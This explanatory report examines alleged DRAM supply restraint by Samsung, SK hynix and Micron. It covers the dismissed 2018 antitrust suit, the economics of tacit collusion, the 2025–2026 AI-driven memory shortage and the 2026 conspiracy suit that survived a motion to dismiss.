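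On appeal, neither side disputed that the buyers had adequately alleged parallel supply cuts. The court had to decide whether eight plus factors, taken together, suggested that the cuts resulted from an agreement. The table condenses two law firms' summaries of the court's answers, Paul, Weiss' *Ninth Circuit Analyzes Parallel Conduct Allegations and Does Not Find "Something More"* (2022) and A&O Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Antitrust Allegations In DRAM Pricing Case* (2022).

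| Plus factor | The appeals court's answer |
|---|---|
| Price signalling | A company that leaks its own plans acts alone, and the alleged conspiracy was about output, not price |
| Complex, simultaneous and unprecedented falls in investment | The companies made their announcements one after another, over two months |
| Supply cuts against self-interest | Samsung had already cut supply alone, and its rivals could rationally follow |
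| Public statements encouraging supply cuts | The companies would probably have told investors the same things without a conspiracy |
| Changed conduct at the start and end of the period | Independent firms reacting to the same market could also cut and expand together |
| Exchanges of information about future supply and demand | The buyers showed that rivals had chances to talk, but not that they did |
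| High market concentration | It makes collusion easier, but also lawful parallel conduct |
| Earlier convictions for price-fixing | They gave the buyers some support, but not enough |

A central dispute in the case was whether cutting supply was in each company's own interest. The buyers argued that a company would not risk a cut unless it knew its rivals would do the same, because they could otherwise take its customers. In the Ninth Circuit's *Indirect Purchaser v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* (2022), the companies had allegedly sacrificed $47 million, $30 million and $27 million in profit. The court thought a "follow the leader" strategy could explain these sacrifices. In this strategy, the largest company cuts first and accepts a temporary loss, and its rivals then decide separately whether to follow.

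The three-firm example shows why this can work. When the firms compete, each makes 22.5 units and earns 506.25. If the leader cuts its output to 15 while the others stay at 22.5, the price rises from 32.50 to 40. The leader's profit falls to 450, and each rival's profit rises to 675. If the rivals then cut to 15 as well, each firm earns 675.

The rivals gain nothing immediately by following, since they already earn 675. But if they refuse, the leader will probably return to 22.5 units and their profit will drop back to 506.25. The leader loses 56.25 in the first quarter and gains 168.75 in every later quarter if the others follow, so one successful quarter would make up for three failed attempts. The firms don't need to speak to each other, but each must be patient enough not to cheat once the price is high.

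Samsung's failed attempt in 2015 damaged the buyers' case. They had alleged that Samsung cut supply before any conspiracy began, so they could hardly argue that no company would do so without an agreement. White also reasoned that if the companies had agreed on the 2016 cuts, Samsung would not have had to lose profits for a quarter while the others waited.

The delay is weaker evidence of independence than the 2015 attempt, because conspirators could stagger their moves to avoid suspicion. The buyers argued that Micron and SK hynix could have profited by taking market share from Samsung, but the court replied that following Samsung was also rational. This reasoning makes it very hard to use self-interest as evidence of conspiracy in a market with three patient firms, because almost any supply cut there would count as rational.

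In public statements, Micron praised the balance between supply and demand "as long as capital discipline is exercised", and Samsung told investors that it would refrain from fighting for volume. White accepted that Micron wanted its competitors to hold back output, but he found nothing to suggest that any company felt bound to do so. The companies often made such remarks in answer to analysts' questions, and Micron told investors that its competitors had not "sent us a memo" and that it was relying on public information.

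White noted that the cartel behind the old convictions had operated in a less concentrated market. Companies that must coordinate with many rivals need an explicit agreement more than companies with only two rivals do.

### What evidence could have saved the case

White wanted the buyers to say who had agreed what with whom, where and when. They came closest with their claims about JEDEC, an industry body that sets technical standards for memory and met six times a year. A confidential witness said that people at these meetings could talk to competitors about future volumes, but did not describe an actual conversation. White compared this with a case against Visa in which the plaintiffs had identified a particular conference panel and the employees who allegedly conspired there.

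Evidence about the purpose of the public statements could also have helped the buyers' case. White discussed an older case about petroleum companies, in which witnesses had testified that they announced price changes publicly only to inform competitors, hoping they would follow. The DRAM buyers alleged only that Samsung had leaked its plans to an analyst, not that the analyst had published them or that Micron and SK hynix had received them.

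Evidence of this kind is usually in the companies' own files, which the buyers could not demand until their complaint survived a motion to dismiss. In the earlier cartel, emails and confessions emerged after prosecutors issued subpoenas and offered leniency. Judges require strong factual allegations in complaints because searching millions of documents is expensive and can push innocent companies into settling. But a well-hidden conspiracy can look the same from outside as lawful restraint in expanding supply, so courts will sometimes dismiss valid claims under this rule.

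The full Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in May 2022, as O'Melveny's *Full 9th Circ. Won't Review Antitrust Suit Against Chipmakers* (2022) reports. Companies that had bought DRAM directly had brought a parallel suit, and they then dropped their own appeal, according to O'Melveny's *Making History*. (O'Melveny represented Samsung.)

### How capacity discipline works

The buyers had described what the industry calls capacity discipline, in which producers hold back investment or output growth to support prices, with or without an agreement. DRAM factories normally run at full capacity. SK hynix (2026) told investors in *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1*, a filing for its US share sale, that its factories operate at full utilisation every day of the year. A company therefore controls its supply mainly through investment, by choosing how many machines to buy and how quickly to convert its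 lines to denser chips.

Rivals can watch each other's investment decisions because companies announce spending plans to investors. New equipment takes many months to produce chips in volume, so if one company starts to expand, the others have time to respond before its extra chips reach the market. That makes it harder to cheat secretly by expanding than by cutting prices, since a seller can offer one customer a private discount.

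Limited factory capacity also reduces how much a firm can gain by cheating. If no firm in the three-firm example can make more than 20 units, colluding firms still make 15 units each and earn 675 each. A cheating firm would earn 900 by making 30 units, but it can make only 20. These sell at 50 each, so its profit is 20 × 40 = 800.

The limit also softens the punishment. If collusion breaks down, each firm would like to make 22.5 units but has to stop at 20. The price falls to 40, and each earns 20 × 30 = 600 instead of 506.25. Colluding now pays at least as well as cheating when

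δ ≥ (800 − 675)/(800 − 600) = 125/200 = 0.625

Without the limit, the threshold was 0.571. Collusion has become harder to sustain because the limit shrinks the loss from a return to competition by more, in proportion, than it shrinks the gain from cheating. A looser limit can have the opposite effect:

| Most each firm can make | Profit from cheating | Profit from competing | Threshold for δ |
|---|---|---|---|
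| No limit | 900 | 506.25 | 0.571 |
| 22.5 units | 843.75 | 506.25 | 0.500 |
| 20 units | 800 | 600 | 0.625 |
| 16 units | 704 | 672 | 0.906 |

At 22.5 units, firms can still punish a cheat with full force, but the cheat can't expand its output as much, so collusion becomes easier. At 16 units, firms earn almost as much by competing as by colluding, so they have little reason to keep their promises. If such a cartel collapses, buyers gain little, because the price falls only from 55 to 52.

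In *Price Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints*, Brock and Scheinkman (1985) worked out these opposing effects for firms that choose prices instead of quantities. They found that adding a firm does not always weaken a cartel. Each member gets a smaller share of the profit, which makes cheating more tempting, but the industry also has more capacity to punish cheating. In a 1981 draft, they explained that a cartel is weakest when the industry can produce only slightly more than a monopolist would choose to sell.

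In the example, the threshold likewise falls from 0.625 to 0.546 if a fourth firm joins, also limited to 20 units. It then rises to 0.604 with five firms and 0.645 with six. The usual rule that fewer firms collude more easily therefore depends on their having spare capacity.

Earlier economic research had shown that firms without capacity limits find it hardest to collude when demand is falling, because they have less future profit to protect. Fabra (2003), in *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle*, found that tight capacity limits can instead make collusion hardest when demand is growing. When factories are full, firms earn good profits even if they compete, so a firm that breaks a collusive agreement has less to lose.

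High DRAM prices in 2017 are poor evidence of an agreement at that time, because the companies could have charged them without cooperating if their factories were full. The better question is why they had not invested more beforehand. They may have been restraining one another, but each also had a reason to be cautious after the price of a chip had fallen by 60% in two years.

### Evidence from airline earnings calls

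The Ninth Circuit assumed that the companies would have made much the same public statements without a conspiracy. *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry* (Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden, 2021) tested a similar assumption about airlines. In 2015, the US Justice Department began investigating whether large airlines were colluding to limit seats, and passengers sued over executives' repeated references to "capacity discipline".

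The researchers collected 520 transcripts of earnings calls from 11 airlines, covering late 2002 to the end of 2016. They searched for the phrase and read other passages by hand to find statements with the same meaning. The subject came up in 41% of calls by the "legacy" carriers, the older airlines such as American, Delta and United. The researchers then compared these statements with the number of seats each airline offered on each route in the months after a call. They adjusted for lasting differences between routes, each airline's overall plans in a given quarter, and changing demand at each airport.

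When every legacy carrier on a route had talked about capacity discipline, each airline there offered 2.02% fewer seats on average, with an uncertainty range of about 0.8% to 3.2%. That reduction is more than half the size of the typical capacity change, 3.67%, on comparable routes where the carriers had not all talked. Fares also tended to be higher when the carriers talked.

The pattern Aryal and colleagues found fits coordination much better than it fits ordinary announcements to investors. Investors need to know how a company will spend their money, and securities law encourages companies to tell everyone at once. An airline that expects weak demand may simply announce that it will fly less and then do so. If that explained the pattern, seats should also fall when only one carrier talks, or on routes where a carrier has no competitor. The study found no reduction in either case, or when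 all but one of the legacy carriers on a route had talked.

The study relies partly on judgement about which remarks count. In a ProMarket article about an earlier version, the same researchers put the share of legacy carriers' calls that mentioned capacity discipline at 54%. One of their statistical checks is also less reassuring than they suggest. Just before all the carriers on a route talked, seats were about 0.7% higher than expected, a statistically significant difference when the method assumes there should be none. Some of the later fall could therefore be a return to normal.

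Applying the result to memory takes further care, because airlines can move aircraft between routes within weeks, while a chip factory takes years to build. The study could also compare thousands of routes, some with competitors and some without, whereas DRAM makers sell in one world market, which offers no such comparison. The study is still good evidence that public statements can help rivals restrict output. It does not show that the airlines had an agreement, because carriers that merely understood one another's hints would produce the same pattern.

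### What happened to China's inquiry

China is a major buyer of memory, and its authorities examined the price rise before American courts did. The National Development and Reform Commission, which then handled price-fixing cases, investigated Samsung in late 2017, according to SemiMedia's *Following Samsung, Micron became the second company to be inquired* (2018). On 15 May 2018 a new agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation, told Micron it was examining possible collusion among DRAM suppliers, according to the law firm Robbins LLP's *Shareholder Investigation of Micron Technology*. The inquiry soon extended to all three companies. Competition Policy International reported possible fines of between $800 million and $8 billion, based on sales in China in 2016 and 2017.

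In November 2018 Wu Zhenguo, head of the agency's anti-monopoly bureau, said the inquiry had "yielded massive evidence". DatacenterDynamics noted that the agency presented none of it. China was in a trade dispute with the United States at the time, and Silicon UK's *China Finds 'Massive Evidence' Of DRAM Price-Fixing* described suspicions that China might use the inquiry as a bargaining chip.

The agency is not known to have published a decision or imposed a fine. In its 2026 filing, SK hynix describes the new American conspiracy suit among its legal proceedings but does not mention a Chinese inquiry into DRAM prices. This suggests the inquiry is no longer active against SK hynix, but it does not explain why. Without a decision or any published evidence, Wu's statement adds almost nothing to the case that the companies colluded.

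The inquiry may still have affected prices. The American buyers alleged that Samsung signed an agreement with Chinese officials to moderate its price increases in 2018, and that prices began to fall soon after the investigation became public. They presented this as a sign that a conspiracy had ended. White answered that a company under pressure from a regulator would moderate its prices whether or not it had colluded.

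### Whether buyers have a remedy

White wrote in a footnote that the law permits parallel restraint "not because there is no agreement, but because there is no remedy". Like Donald Turner in the 1960s, he thought that a court could bring prices down only by controlling them.

Such control could easily do harm. A judge who forced the companies to expand in 2016, after two years of falling prices, might have deepened the slump. Earlier slumps had driven out Qimonda and Elpida, and losing another producer would have left buyers worse off in the long run.

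The FTC Act lets the FTC challenge "unfair methods of competition" even without an agreement that would violate the Sherman Act. The FTC has used this power against companies that invited a rival to collude, whether or not the rival accepted. In 2006 it charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, with using an earnings call to propose an end to a price war with its only competitor. Valassis settled and agreed not to do it again. However, buyers cannot sue for damages under the FTC Act, and a company can usually avoid a challenge by describing its own plans without proposing anything to its rivals.

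Merger control can help earlier, by keeping enough competitors in a market that they find it harder to keep holding back supply. By 2018 it was too late for this to help DRAM buyers, and blocking mergers would not have saved producers that were running out of money. When three firms limit supply independently and without improper communication, American buyers who pay more as a result have no claim for compensation under federal antitrust law. They have to wait for one of the three to increase supply or for a new producer to grow.

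## The 2025 and 2026 memory shortage

DRAM cost roughly four times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as it had a year earlier. The makers say that AI companies' demand has grown faster than anyone can build factories. Another explanation is that the makers have held back supply. Both accounts start with the slump of 2022 and 2023, when all three large producers were losing money and cut back.

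### The slump of 2022 and 2023

Memory makers have long swung between shortage and glut. According to Fortune (2026), when prices jump, makers overinvest, the new supply floods the market and prices collapse. Makers then pull back until the next shortage. The glut of 2022 followed a pandemic boom in PCs, phones and servers. When sales of these products fell, memory makers and their customers held far more memory than they needed.

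Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year, as its revenue halved to $15.5 billion. SK hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won (about $6 billion) in calendar 2023, and Samsung's chip division lost 14.9 trillion won (about $11 billion).

SK hynix announced in October 2022 that it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. In November Micron said it would start about 20% fewer wafers, and it later deepened the cut to nearly 30%. Samsung did not announce a production cut until April 2023, on the day it reported a 96% fall in quarterly profit. Buyers had alleged a different order for the 2016 cuts, with Samsung cutting first and the others following.

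Starting fewer wafers reduces output within months, and a memory maker can reverse the decision about as quickly. Cancelling equipment orders and postponing factory construction has little effect at first but can reduce output for years, because factories take so long to build. So the investment cuts of 2022 and 2023 were still limiting supply when AI demand surged in 2025.

### How HBM displaces conventional DRAM

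HBM and conventional DRAM compete for the same wafers, machines and factory space. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) puts the trade-off between HBM and DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers, at three to one, meaning that a wafer yields about a third as many bits of HBM as of DDR5. HBM yields fewer bits because each die needs extra room for its vertical connections and wide interface, and because one faulty die can ruin a whole stack. The ratio rises with each generation of HBM. By June 2026, the Micron executive Manish Bhatia was describing it as more than three to one, according to S&P Global (2026).

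Suppose a maker processes 100,000 wafers a month and raises the share it uses for HBM from 10% to 25%. Measured in wafers' worth of DDR5, its output changes as follows:

| | 10% of wafers for HBM | 25% of wafers for HBM | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional DRAM | 90,000 | 75,000 | −15,000 |
| HBM, at three to one | 3,333 | 8,333 | +5,000 |
| Total | 93,333 | 83,333 | −10,000 |

Conventional output falls by 17%. If better technology later put 20% more bits on every wafer, conventional output would only return to its starting level (75,000 × 1.2 = 90,000). At a ratio of four to one, the same amount of HBM would take 33,333 wafers, and conventional output would fall by 26%.

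A maker choosing between the two products will compare what each earns per wafer. If a gigabit of HBM takes three times as much wafer area as a gigabit of conventional DRAM, it has to sell for three times as much to bring in the same revenue, before the extra cost of stacking. When DRAM sold for 20 to 30 cents a gigabit, HBM had to sell for 60 to 90 cents. By the third quarter of 2026 the average price of all DRAM had reached $1.90, according to the research firm Counterpoint, so HBM would have had to sell for about $5.70. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* quotes Counterpoint's research director, MS Hwang, as saying that HBM4 was heading toward $4.

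At these prices, makers would have earned more in 2026 by moving wafers back to conventional DRAM. Contracts help explain why they did not. Micron had agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 HBM supply by December 2025, before most of the rise in conventional prices. HBM prices fell over the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*, because the older HBM3E became cheaper and HBM4 arrived late. Makers also have reason to keep Nvidia supplied even when another product is more profitable for a few quarters.

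The shortage extends beyond HBM because AI data centres also need a lot of conventional DRAM. AI agents, which carry out long tasks using other software, rely heavily on CPUs as well as accelerators. Counterpoint found that cloud companies now install one CPU for every two GPUs, up from one for every four, as 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026) reports. Each CPU in Nvidia's Vera Rubin system has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

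HBM revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but revenue from DDR memory, the type in PCs and servers, rose sixfold. HBM's share of DRAM revenue therefore fell by more than half. Bernstein estimates that Samsung's and SK hynix's HBM sales that quarter came to only 8% of all DRAM revenue.

### The end of DDR4 and Crucial

Makers also withdrew from older and less profitable parts of the market. In June 2025 Micron told customers that it would stop shipping most DDR4, the standard before DDR5, within two to three quarters, according to *Q3-25 Earnings Release and Analyst Call*, an investor's notes on a Motley Fool forum. Micron did not make DDR4 on its two newest manufacturing processes, so every DDR4 order took up capacity on an older line that produced fewer bits per wafer. Samsung and SK hynix reportedly planned to phase out DDR4 too, then kept some lines running longer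 when its price jumped. Micron still makes some DDR4 in Virginia for car and industrial customers, who can't easily redesign their products.

Converting an old production line to DDR5 increases the total supply of bits but doesn't help customers whose equipment accepts only DDR4. By October 2026, the older and slower DDR4 had become more expensive per gigabit than DDR5. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip for PCs cost a record $27.50, or $3.44 a gigabit, while the September contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip was $48, or $3.00 a gigabit.

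On 3 December 2025 Micron announced it would close Crucial, the brand under which it had sold memory modules and storage drives to consumers since the 1990s. Shipments were to end in February 2026. Micron said AI data centres had pushed up demand and that it wanted to improve supply to larger customers in faster-growing markets.

When Micron closed Crucial, it moved chips from one group of buyers to another. This hurt people building or upgrading their own PCs, but Micron closed no factories and world output did not change. Its stated reason also made commercial sense at the time. In the quarter that ended just before the announcement, Micron's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) was 66% on memory for large cloud companies and 54% on memory for phones and PCs.

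That gap soon closed. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that the client business was the only part of Micron to ship less memory in the latest quarter, and that higher prices drove the business's revenue. Buyers with no connection to AI are also paying higher prices. In the quarter to May 2026, Micron reported an operating margin of 75% on memory for cars and industrial equipment, up from 11% a year earlier.

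### Prices, shipments and profits

TrendForce put DRAM revenue at $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Evertiq, *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25*, 2025) and at $192.6 billion a year later. The steepest rise came in early 2026, when contract prices for conventional DRAM nearly doubled in one quarter (Evertiq, *DRAM prices surge*, 2026).

| Quarter | DRAM revenue | Change in revenue from previous quarter | Change in conventional contract prices |
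|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $41.4 billion | +31% | Not given |
| Q4 2025 | $53.6 billion | +29% | +45–50% (forecast) |
| Q1 2026 | $97.0 billion | +81% | +93–98% |
| Q2 2026 | $154.7 billion | +60% | Not given |
| Q3 2026 | $192.6 billion | +24.5% | +13–18% (estimate) |
| Q4 2026 | Not yet known | Not yet known | +10–15% (forecast) |

Counterpoint's figures are close to TrendForce's. It found that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, or 4.69 times as much, while shipments measured in bits grew by only about 4%. If both figures covered a full year, the average price would have risen to

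4.69 / 1.04 ≈ 4.5 times its earlier level

But the 4% is growth since the second quarter, according to 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026) and 东方财富网's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元 同比大增369%* (2026). For all of 2026, Micron expected the industry to ship about 20% more bits than in 2025. At that growth rate, revenue 4.69 times as high as a year earlier implies an average price about 3.9 times as high (4.69 / 1.2). Some products' prices rose more. A 16-gigabit DDR5 chip went from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

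Nearly all of the extra revenue became profit. In the quarter to early September 2026, Micron had revenue of $54.2 billion and a gross margin of 87%, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), which implies production costs of about $7 billion. Those costs were about $6.1 billion a year earlier, when revenue was $11.3 billion and the gross margin was about 46%. Production costs therefore rose by around 15% while revenue nearly quintupled. Micron's operating margin rose from 32.3% to 80.7%, according to 박's *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (2026). These figures include Micron's flash storage, which also became more expensive.

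Samsung made a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won, roughly $80 billion, in the third quarter, even though its phone business lost money. TechRadar reports that phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* forecasts that the three large makers will earn about $1.7 trillion in operating profit from DRAM between 2026 and 2028.

Price rises have slowed since the spring. According to TrendForce, this is because long-term agreements cap the price of nearly half of what customers buy, and PC and phone makers can't absorb much more. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that the firm expects conventional DRAM prices to rise 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second, and 0–5% in each of the last two. Compounded with the forecast for late 2026, these rises would leave prices 19–51%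 higher at the end of 2027 than in the third quarter of 2026.

Forecasters disagree on exactly how prices will move. Less than two weeks earlier, TrendForce had expected price rises to accelerate in early 2027. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of that year. Few people in the industry predict a fall, but forecasts made late in a boom deserve some suspicion, given how previous booms ended.

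### When new factories will open

A maker can add some output by upgrading existing lines, but each new process is harder to develop than the last and brings a smaller gain. Large increases need new cleanrooms, the sealed and filtered halls where the machines stand. Cleanrooms require permits, power and skilled construction workers, all of which are in short supply. Micron gave these dates in December 2025:

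| Micron site | Stage | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, first factory | First wafers | Mid-2027 |
| Singapore, HBM packaging | Meaningful addition to HBM supply | 2027 |
| Idaho, second factory | Construction begins in 2026 | In operation by the end of 2028 |
| New York, first factory | Construction begins in early 2026 | Supply from 2030 |

Micron broke ground on the first Idaho factory in September 2022, nearly five years before its first wafers are due. Volume production will take longer. In September 2025, Micron expected the first wafers in the second half of 2027, so the shortage has brought them forward by only a few months.

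The South Korean makers have similar timetables. Samsung restarted construction of its fifth Pyeongtaek factory in November 2025 and aims to open it in 2028. SK hynix expected to finish the first factory on its new site at Yongin in 2027. Counterpoint does not expect the industry's main new factories to start production before 2028.

Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors on 30 September 2026 that supply would be much tighter in the company's 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026, according to *美光电话会* (鲍, 2026). He said he could not see when supply would catch up with demand, even counting the cleanrooms planned across the industry. He had an interest in saying so, because customers who expect a long shortage are more willing to sign long contracts at high prices. Buyers had already committed to more than 75% of Micron's 2027 output.

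### Surprise demand or restrained supply

The makers' explanation and the claim that they held supply back lead to different expectations about what should have happened.

| | If demand outran construction | If makers held supply back | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Spending rises quickly, but output follows years later | Makers spend less than their profits would justify | Spending rose sharply, but more slowly than revenue |
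| Inventories | Makers' stocks run down | Stocks build up if makers withhold finished chips | Stocks fell to historic lows |
| Factory use | Factories run at full capacity | Lines stand idle if makers cut production | SK hynix reports full use, and Micron says it is maximising output |
| Margins | Very high | Very high | Very high |

Evidence on inventories and factory use suggests that makers are not hoarding chips or leaving machines idle. *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that suppliers' stocks were at historic lows in the second quarter of 2026. The evidence on factory use comes from the companies themselves, but SK hynix made its statement in a securities filing, where a false claim could lead to penalties.

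The one contrary report is Han (2026), *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, an article in the Taiwanese trade publication Digitimes. Han wrote that manufacturers were restricting shipments, and industry sources told Han that supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30% to 50% over the next two to three quarters. TrendForce expects shipments to grow in the fourth quarter as suppliers expand. Both could be right if Han's sources were describing the supply left for smaller buyers after the big cloud companies take their share. A fall of 30% or more in total output would be hard to hide, and the shipment data show no sign of one.

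Full factories and empty warehouses do not rule out capacity discipline, however, because the makers may have built too few factories.

Micron's recent capital spending looks like an attempt to catch up. The company raised its planned spending for the 2026 financial year from $18 billion to $20 billion in December 2025, and to more than $25 billion by March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). It now plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 financial year and more in the second half, with most of the increase going to construction.

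But revenue has grown faster than investment. In the quarter to November 2025, Micron invested $4.5 billion, a third of its revenue. If quarterly revenue stays at the $61.5 billion Micron forecasts for the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, an investment of $25 billion will be about a fifth of revenue for that half-year. Micron also intends to return all its excess cash to shareholders over time. A company that was holding back would be expected to do this, but so would one that could not hire builders or get machines any faster.

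The size of Micron's forecast revisions suggests that the jump in demand surprised it. Within three months in late 2025, it raised its estimate of that year's growth in server sales from 10% to the high teens and moved the date when it expected the HBM market to reach $100 billion from 2030 to 2028. But according to notes on its June 2025 call, Micron had also planned to expand its output of conventional DRAM more slowly than demand and make up the difference from stock. That was a normal way to clear inventory left over from the slump, but it left the company with less to sell when orders jumped. Even in December, when customers could not get enough memory, Micron promised investors that it would stay "disciplined with our capex plans".

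A rough calculation shows why a large maker might hold back supply without any agreement. Over a period this short, a price elasticity of −0.2 for DRAM, meaning that buyers barely cut their purchases when prices rise, is much more believable than the usual estimate of −1. With an elasticity of −0.2, demand at the old price would have grown by about 58% in a year, compared with supply growth of 20%. The usual estimate cannot be right here, because it would mean that buyers wanted 4.69 times as much memory at the old price as they had a year earlier.

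With an elasticity of −0.2, small changes in supply cause large changes in price. The next table shows what would happen if one maker produced 10% more and the others changed nothing. It uses shares of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 to approximate shares of output.

| Maker | Share of DRAM revenue | Effect on the market price | Effect on its own revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 37.8% | −17% | −9% |
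| SK hynix | 28.7% | −13% | −5% |
| Micron | 20.6% | −10% | −1% |
| CXMT | 9% | −4% | +5% |
| Nanya | 2.2% | −1% | +9% |

Samsung would lose revenue by expanding, even before paying for the extra chips, because the lower price would apply to everything it sells. Nanya would gain, because the lower price would mostly reduce other companies' revenue. A small expansion raises a maker's revenue only if its market share is below the absolute value of the elasticity, here 20%. Each of the three largest makers therefore has a reason of its own to be cautious about expanding. Buyers may argue that the makers also coordinated, and a court will consider that claim in the 2026 suit.

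The calculation applies less well to new factories. A factory produces chips for many years, which gives buyers time to redesign their products and rivals time to build. If the elasticity over those years is −0.5, all five companies would gain revenue by expanding. A maker that deliberately underbuilt in 2023 would also have needed to foresee the AI boom, and Micron's forecasts suggest the company did not. Surprise demand and slow construction therefore probably explain most of the shortage. Caution after the slump made the shortage worse and could have raised prices a lot. At an elasticity of −0.2, 10% more output from the whole industry would have lowered the price by 38%.

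### How far smaller makers can help

Smaller makers' revenue has grown, as one would expect from the table. Nanya's rose by 60% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to $4.2 billion. Winbond's grew by 49% to $1.5 billion, and PSMC's revenue from DRAM sold under its own name grew by 74% to $200 million. Evertiq reports that all three are filling gaps the largest makers left in older products.

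They are too small to end the shortage. Together they had 3% of the market's revenue, so if they all raised output by a fifth, world supply would grow by only about 0.6%. Much of their revenue growth also came from higher prices, and their older processes can't make the most advanced server memory. But they can help customers who still need DDR4, such as makers of televisions and industrial controllers.

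CXMT's share of DRAM revenue rose from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 10% a year later, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), before slipping to 9% in the third quarter. Its revenue that quarter was about eight times that of a year earlier. If its prices rose fourfold, like the market average, its output roughly doubled. The actual increase in output was probably smaller, because CXMT sells conventional DRAM, whose price rose faster than the average. CXMT has also moved into servers, where demand is strongest. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis* reports that its server revenue has overtaken its mobile revenue for the first time.

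If CXMT doubled its output again and demand stayed flat, world supply would rise by about 9%, enough to cut prices by around a third at an elasticity of −0.2. But demand is growing, and the industry fell far short of it in 2026 despite shipping about 20% more memory. Export controls also limit which machines CXMT can buy, and Counterpoint expects its share to come under pressure as rivals ship more of the expensive HBM4.

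EconoTimes reports that most of China's planned new capacity should be available within two years. Samsung's and Micron's next large factories are due at about the same time, so if AI spending slows before then, the industry could go from shortage to another glut.

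## The 2026 conspiracy suit against Samsung, SK hynix and Micron

On 25 June 2026, 17 buyers sued Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in federal court in Northern California, accusing them of agreeing to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM. The plaintiffs in *Garciaguirre v. Samsung Electronics* are 14 individuals and three small PC businesses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron sued over alleged DRAM price fixing*. In November, Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case. It has gone further than the suit over 2016–2018 prices, which ended before the companies had to hand over any internal documents.

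### What the buyers allege

Caixin's *存储三巨头三星、SK海力士、美光遭反垄断诉讼 美法院驳回撤诉申请* (2026) reports that the buyers accuse the companies of acting together since October 2022. The buyers say the companies cut production, moved capacity to HBM, withdrew from DDR4 and then failed to expand conventional output when prices reached record highs. "None of the three used the others' retreat to expand and win customers," the buyers wrote, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Memory crisis heads to court*.

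The plaintiffs bought products containing DRAM rather than chips directly from the makers. Since the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *Illinois Brick*, indirect buyers have generally been unable to recover damages under federal antitrust law, though they can ask for an injunction. The plaintiffs therefore added claims under the laws of California, Florida, Minnesota, New York and Wisconsin. Both sides agree that the state claims succeed or fail with the federal one, according to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026).

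The plaintiffs seek triple damages and an order to end the alleged restrictions. To show that device makers passed higher memory prices on to consumers, they cite Apple's recent price increases for iPads and Macs. Apple said it had never seen the price of a component rise so much so quickly. The original 2018 complaint failed partly because the buyers had not shown a link between memory prices and device prices.

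Reports differ on the size and period of the alleged price increase. PC Gamer quotes the complaint as alleging an increase of "approximately 700% in a four-year period", while LitNews reports an alleged increase of 697% over 18 months. Either figure means the price rose to about eight times its starting level. The complaint may contain both figures, and both could be right if DRAM cost about the same in mid-2022 as it did around the end of 2024.

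The shorter period gives a better picture because the market slumped after the 2022 production cuts, and the steepest price rise came in early 2026. A four-year figure could suggest that prices had climbed steadily since the companies first cut production.

### What a refusal to dismiss means

The companies had jointly moved to dismiss the suit by early September. MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron move to dismiss US DRAM price-fixing claims* (2026) reports that they argued the buyers were recycling claims the Ninth Circuit had already rejected, and that the AI boom did not change the fundamental story. Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed* reports that they called the suit a "repackaged version" of the earlier one.

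When a judge considers a motion to dismiss, neither side presents evidence. The judge assumes that the buyers' factual allegations are true and asks whether they make an agreement among the companies plausible. The companies can point out gaps in the complaint, but they must wait until later in the case to dispute it with facts of their own.

Wise denied the motion on Saturday, 14 November 2026. LitNews, Caixin and the Japanese trade site GameBusiness (松本, 2026, *サムスンなどメモリ大手3社、カルテル疑惑の“DRAM価格高騰”巡る訴訟が継続へ*) all give that date. The companies must file their formal answers by 7 December, and the first case management conference is on 12 January 2027.

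Before a trial, the buyers must persuade Wise to let them represent a class of similar buyers. Once both sides have gathered evidence, the companies can also ask her to rule for them without a trial. To defeat that request, the buyers would need evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently, which is much harder than alleging a plausible conspiracy in a complaint.

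### The first cuts and the move to HBM

SK hynix and Micron announced production cuts three weeks apart in late 2022, and Samsung followed about four and a half months later. The companies argued that these gaps undermined the claim of parallel action. Wise held that Samsung's delay was not long enough to defeat that claim at this stage. The delay could still weaken the buyers' case later. Tom's Hardware pointed out before the ruling that SK hynix and Micron were losing money when they cut production, so each had its own reason to do so.

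Wise also found parallel conduct in the companies' move to HBM and their exit from DDR4. She set aside the allegations about DDR3, an even older type of memory, because the buyers' complaint said Micron had kept making it.

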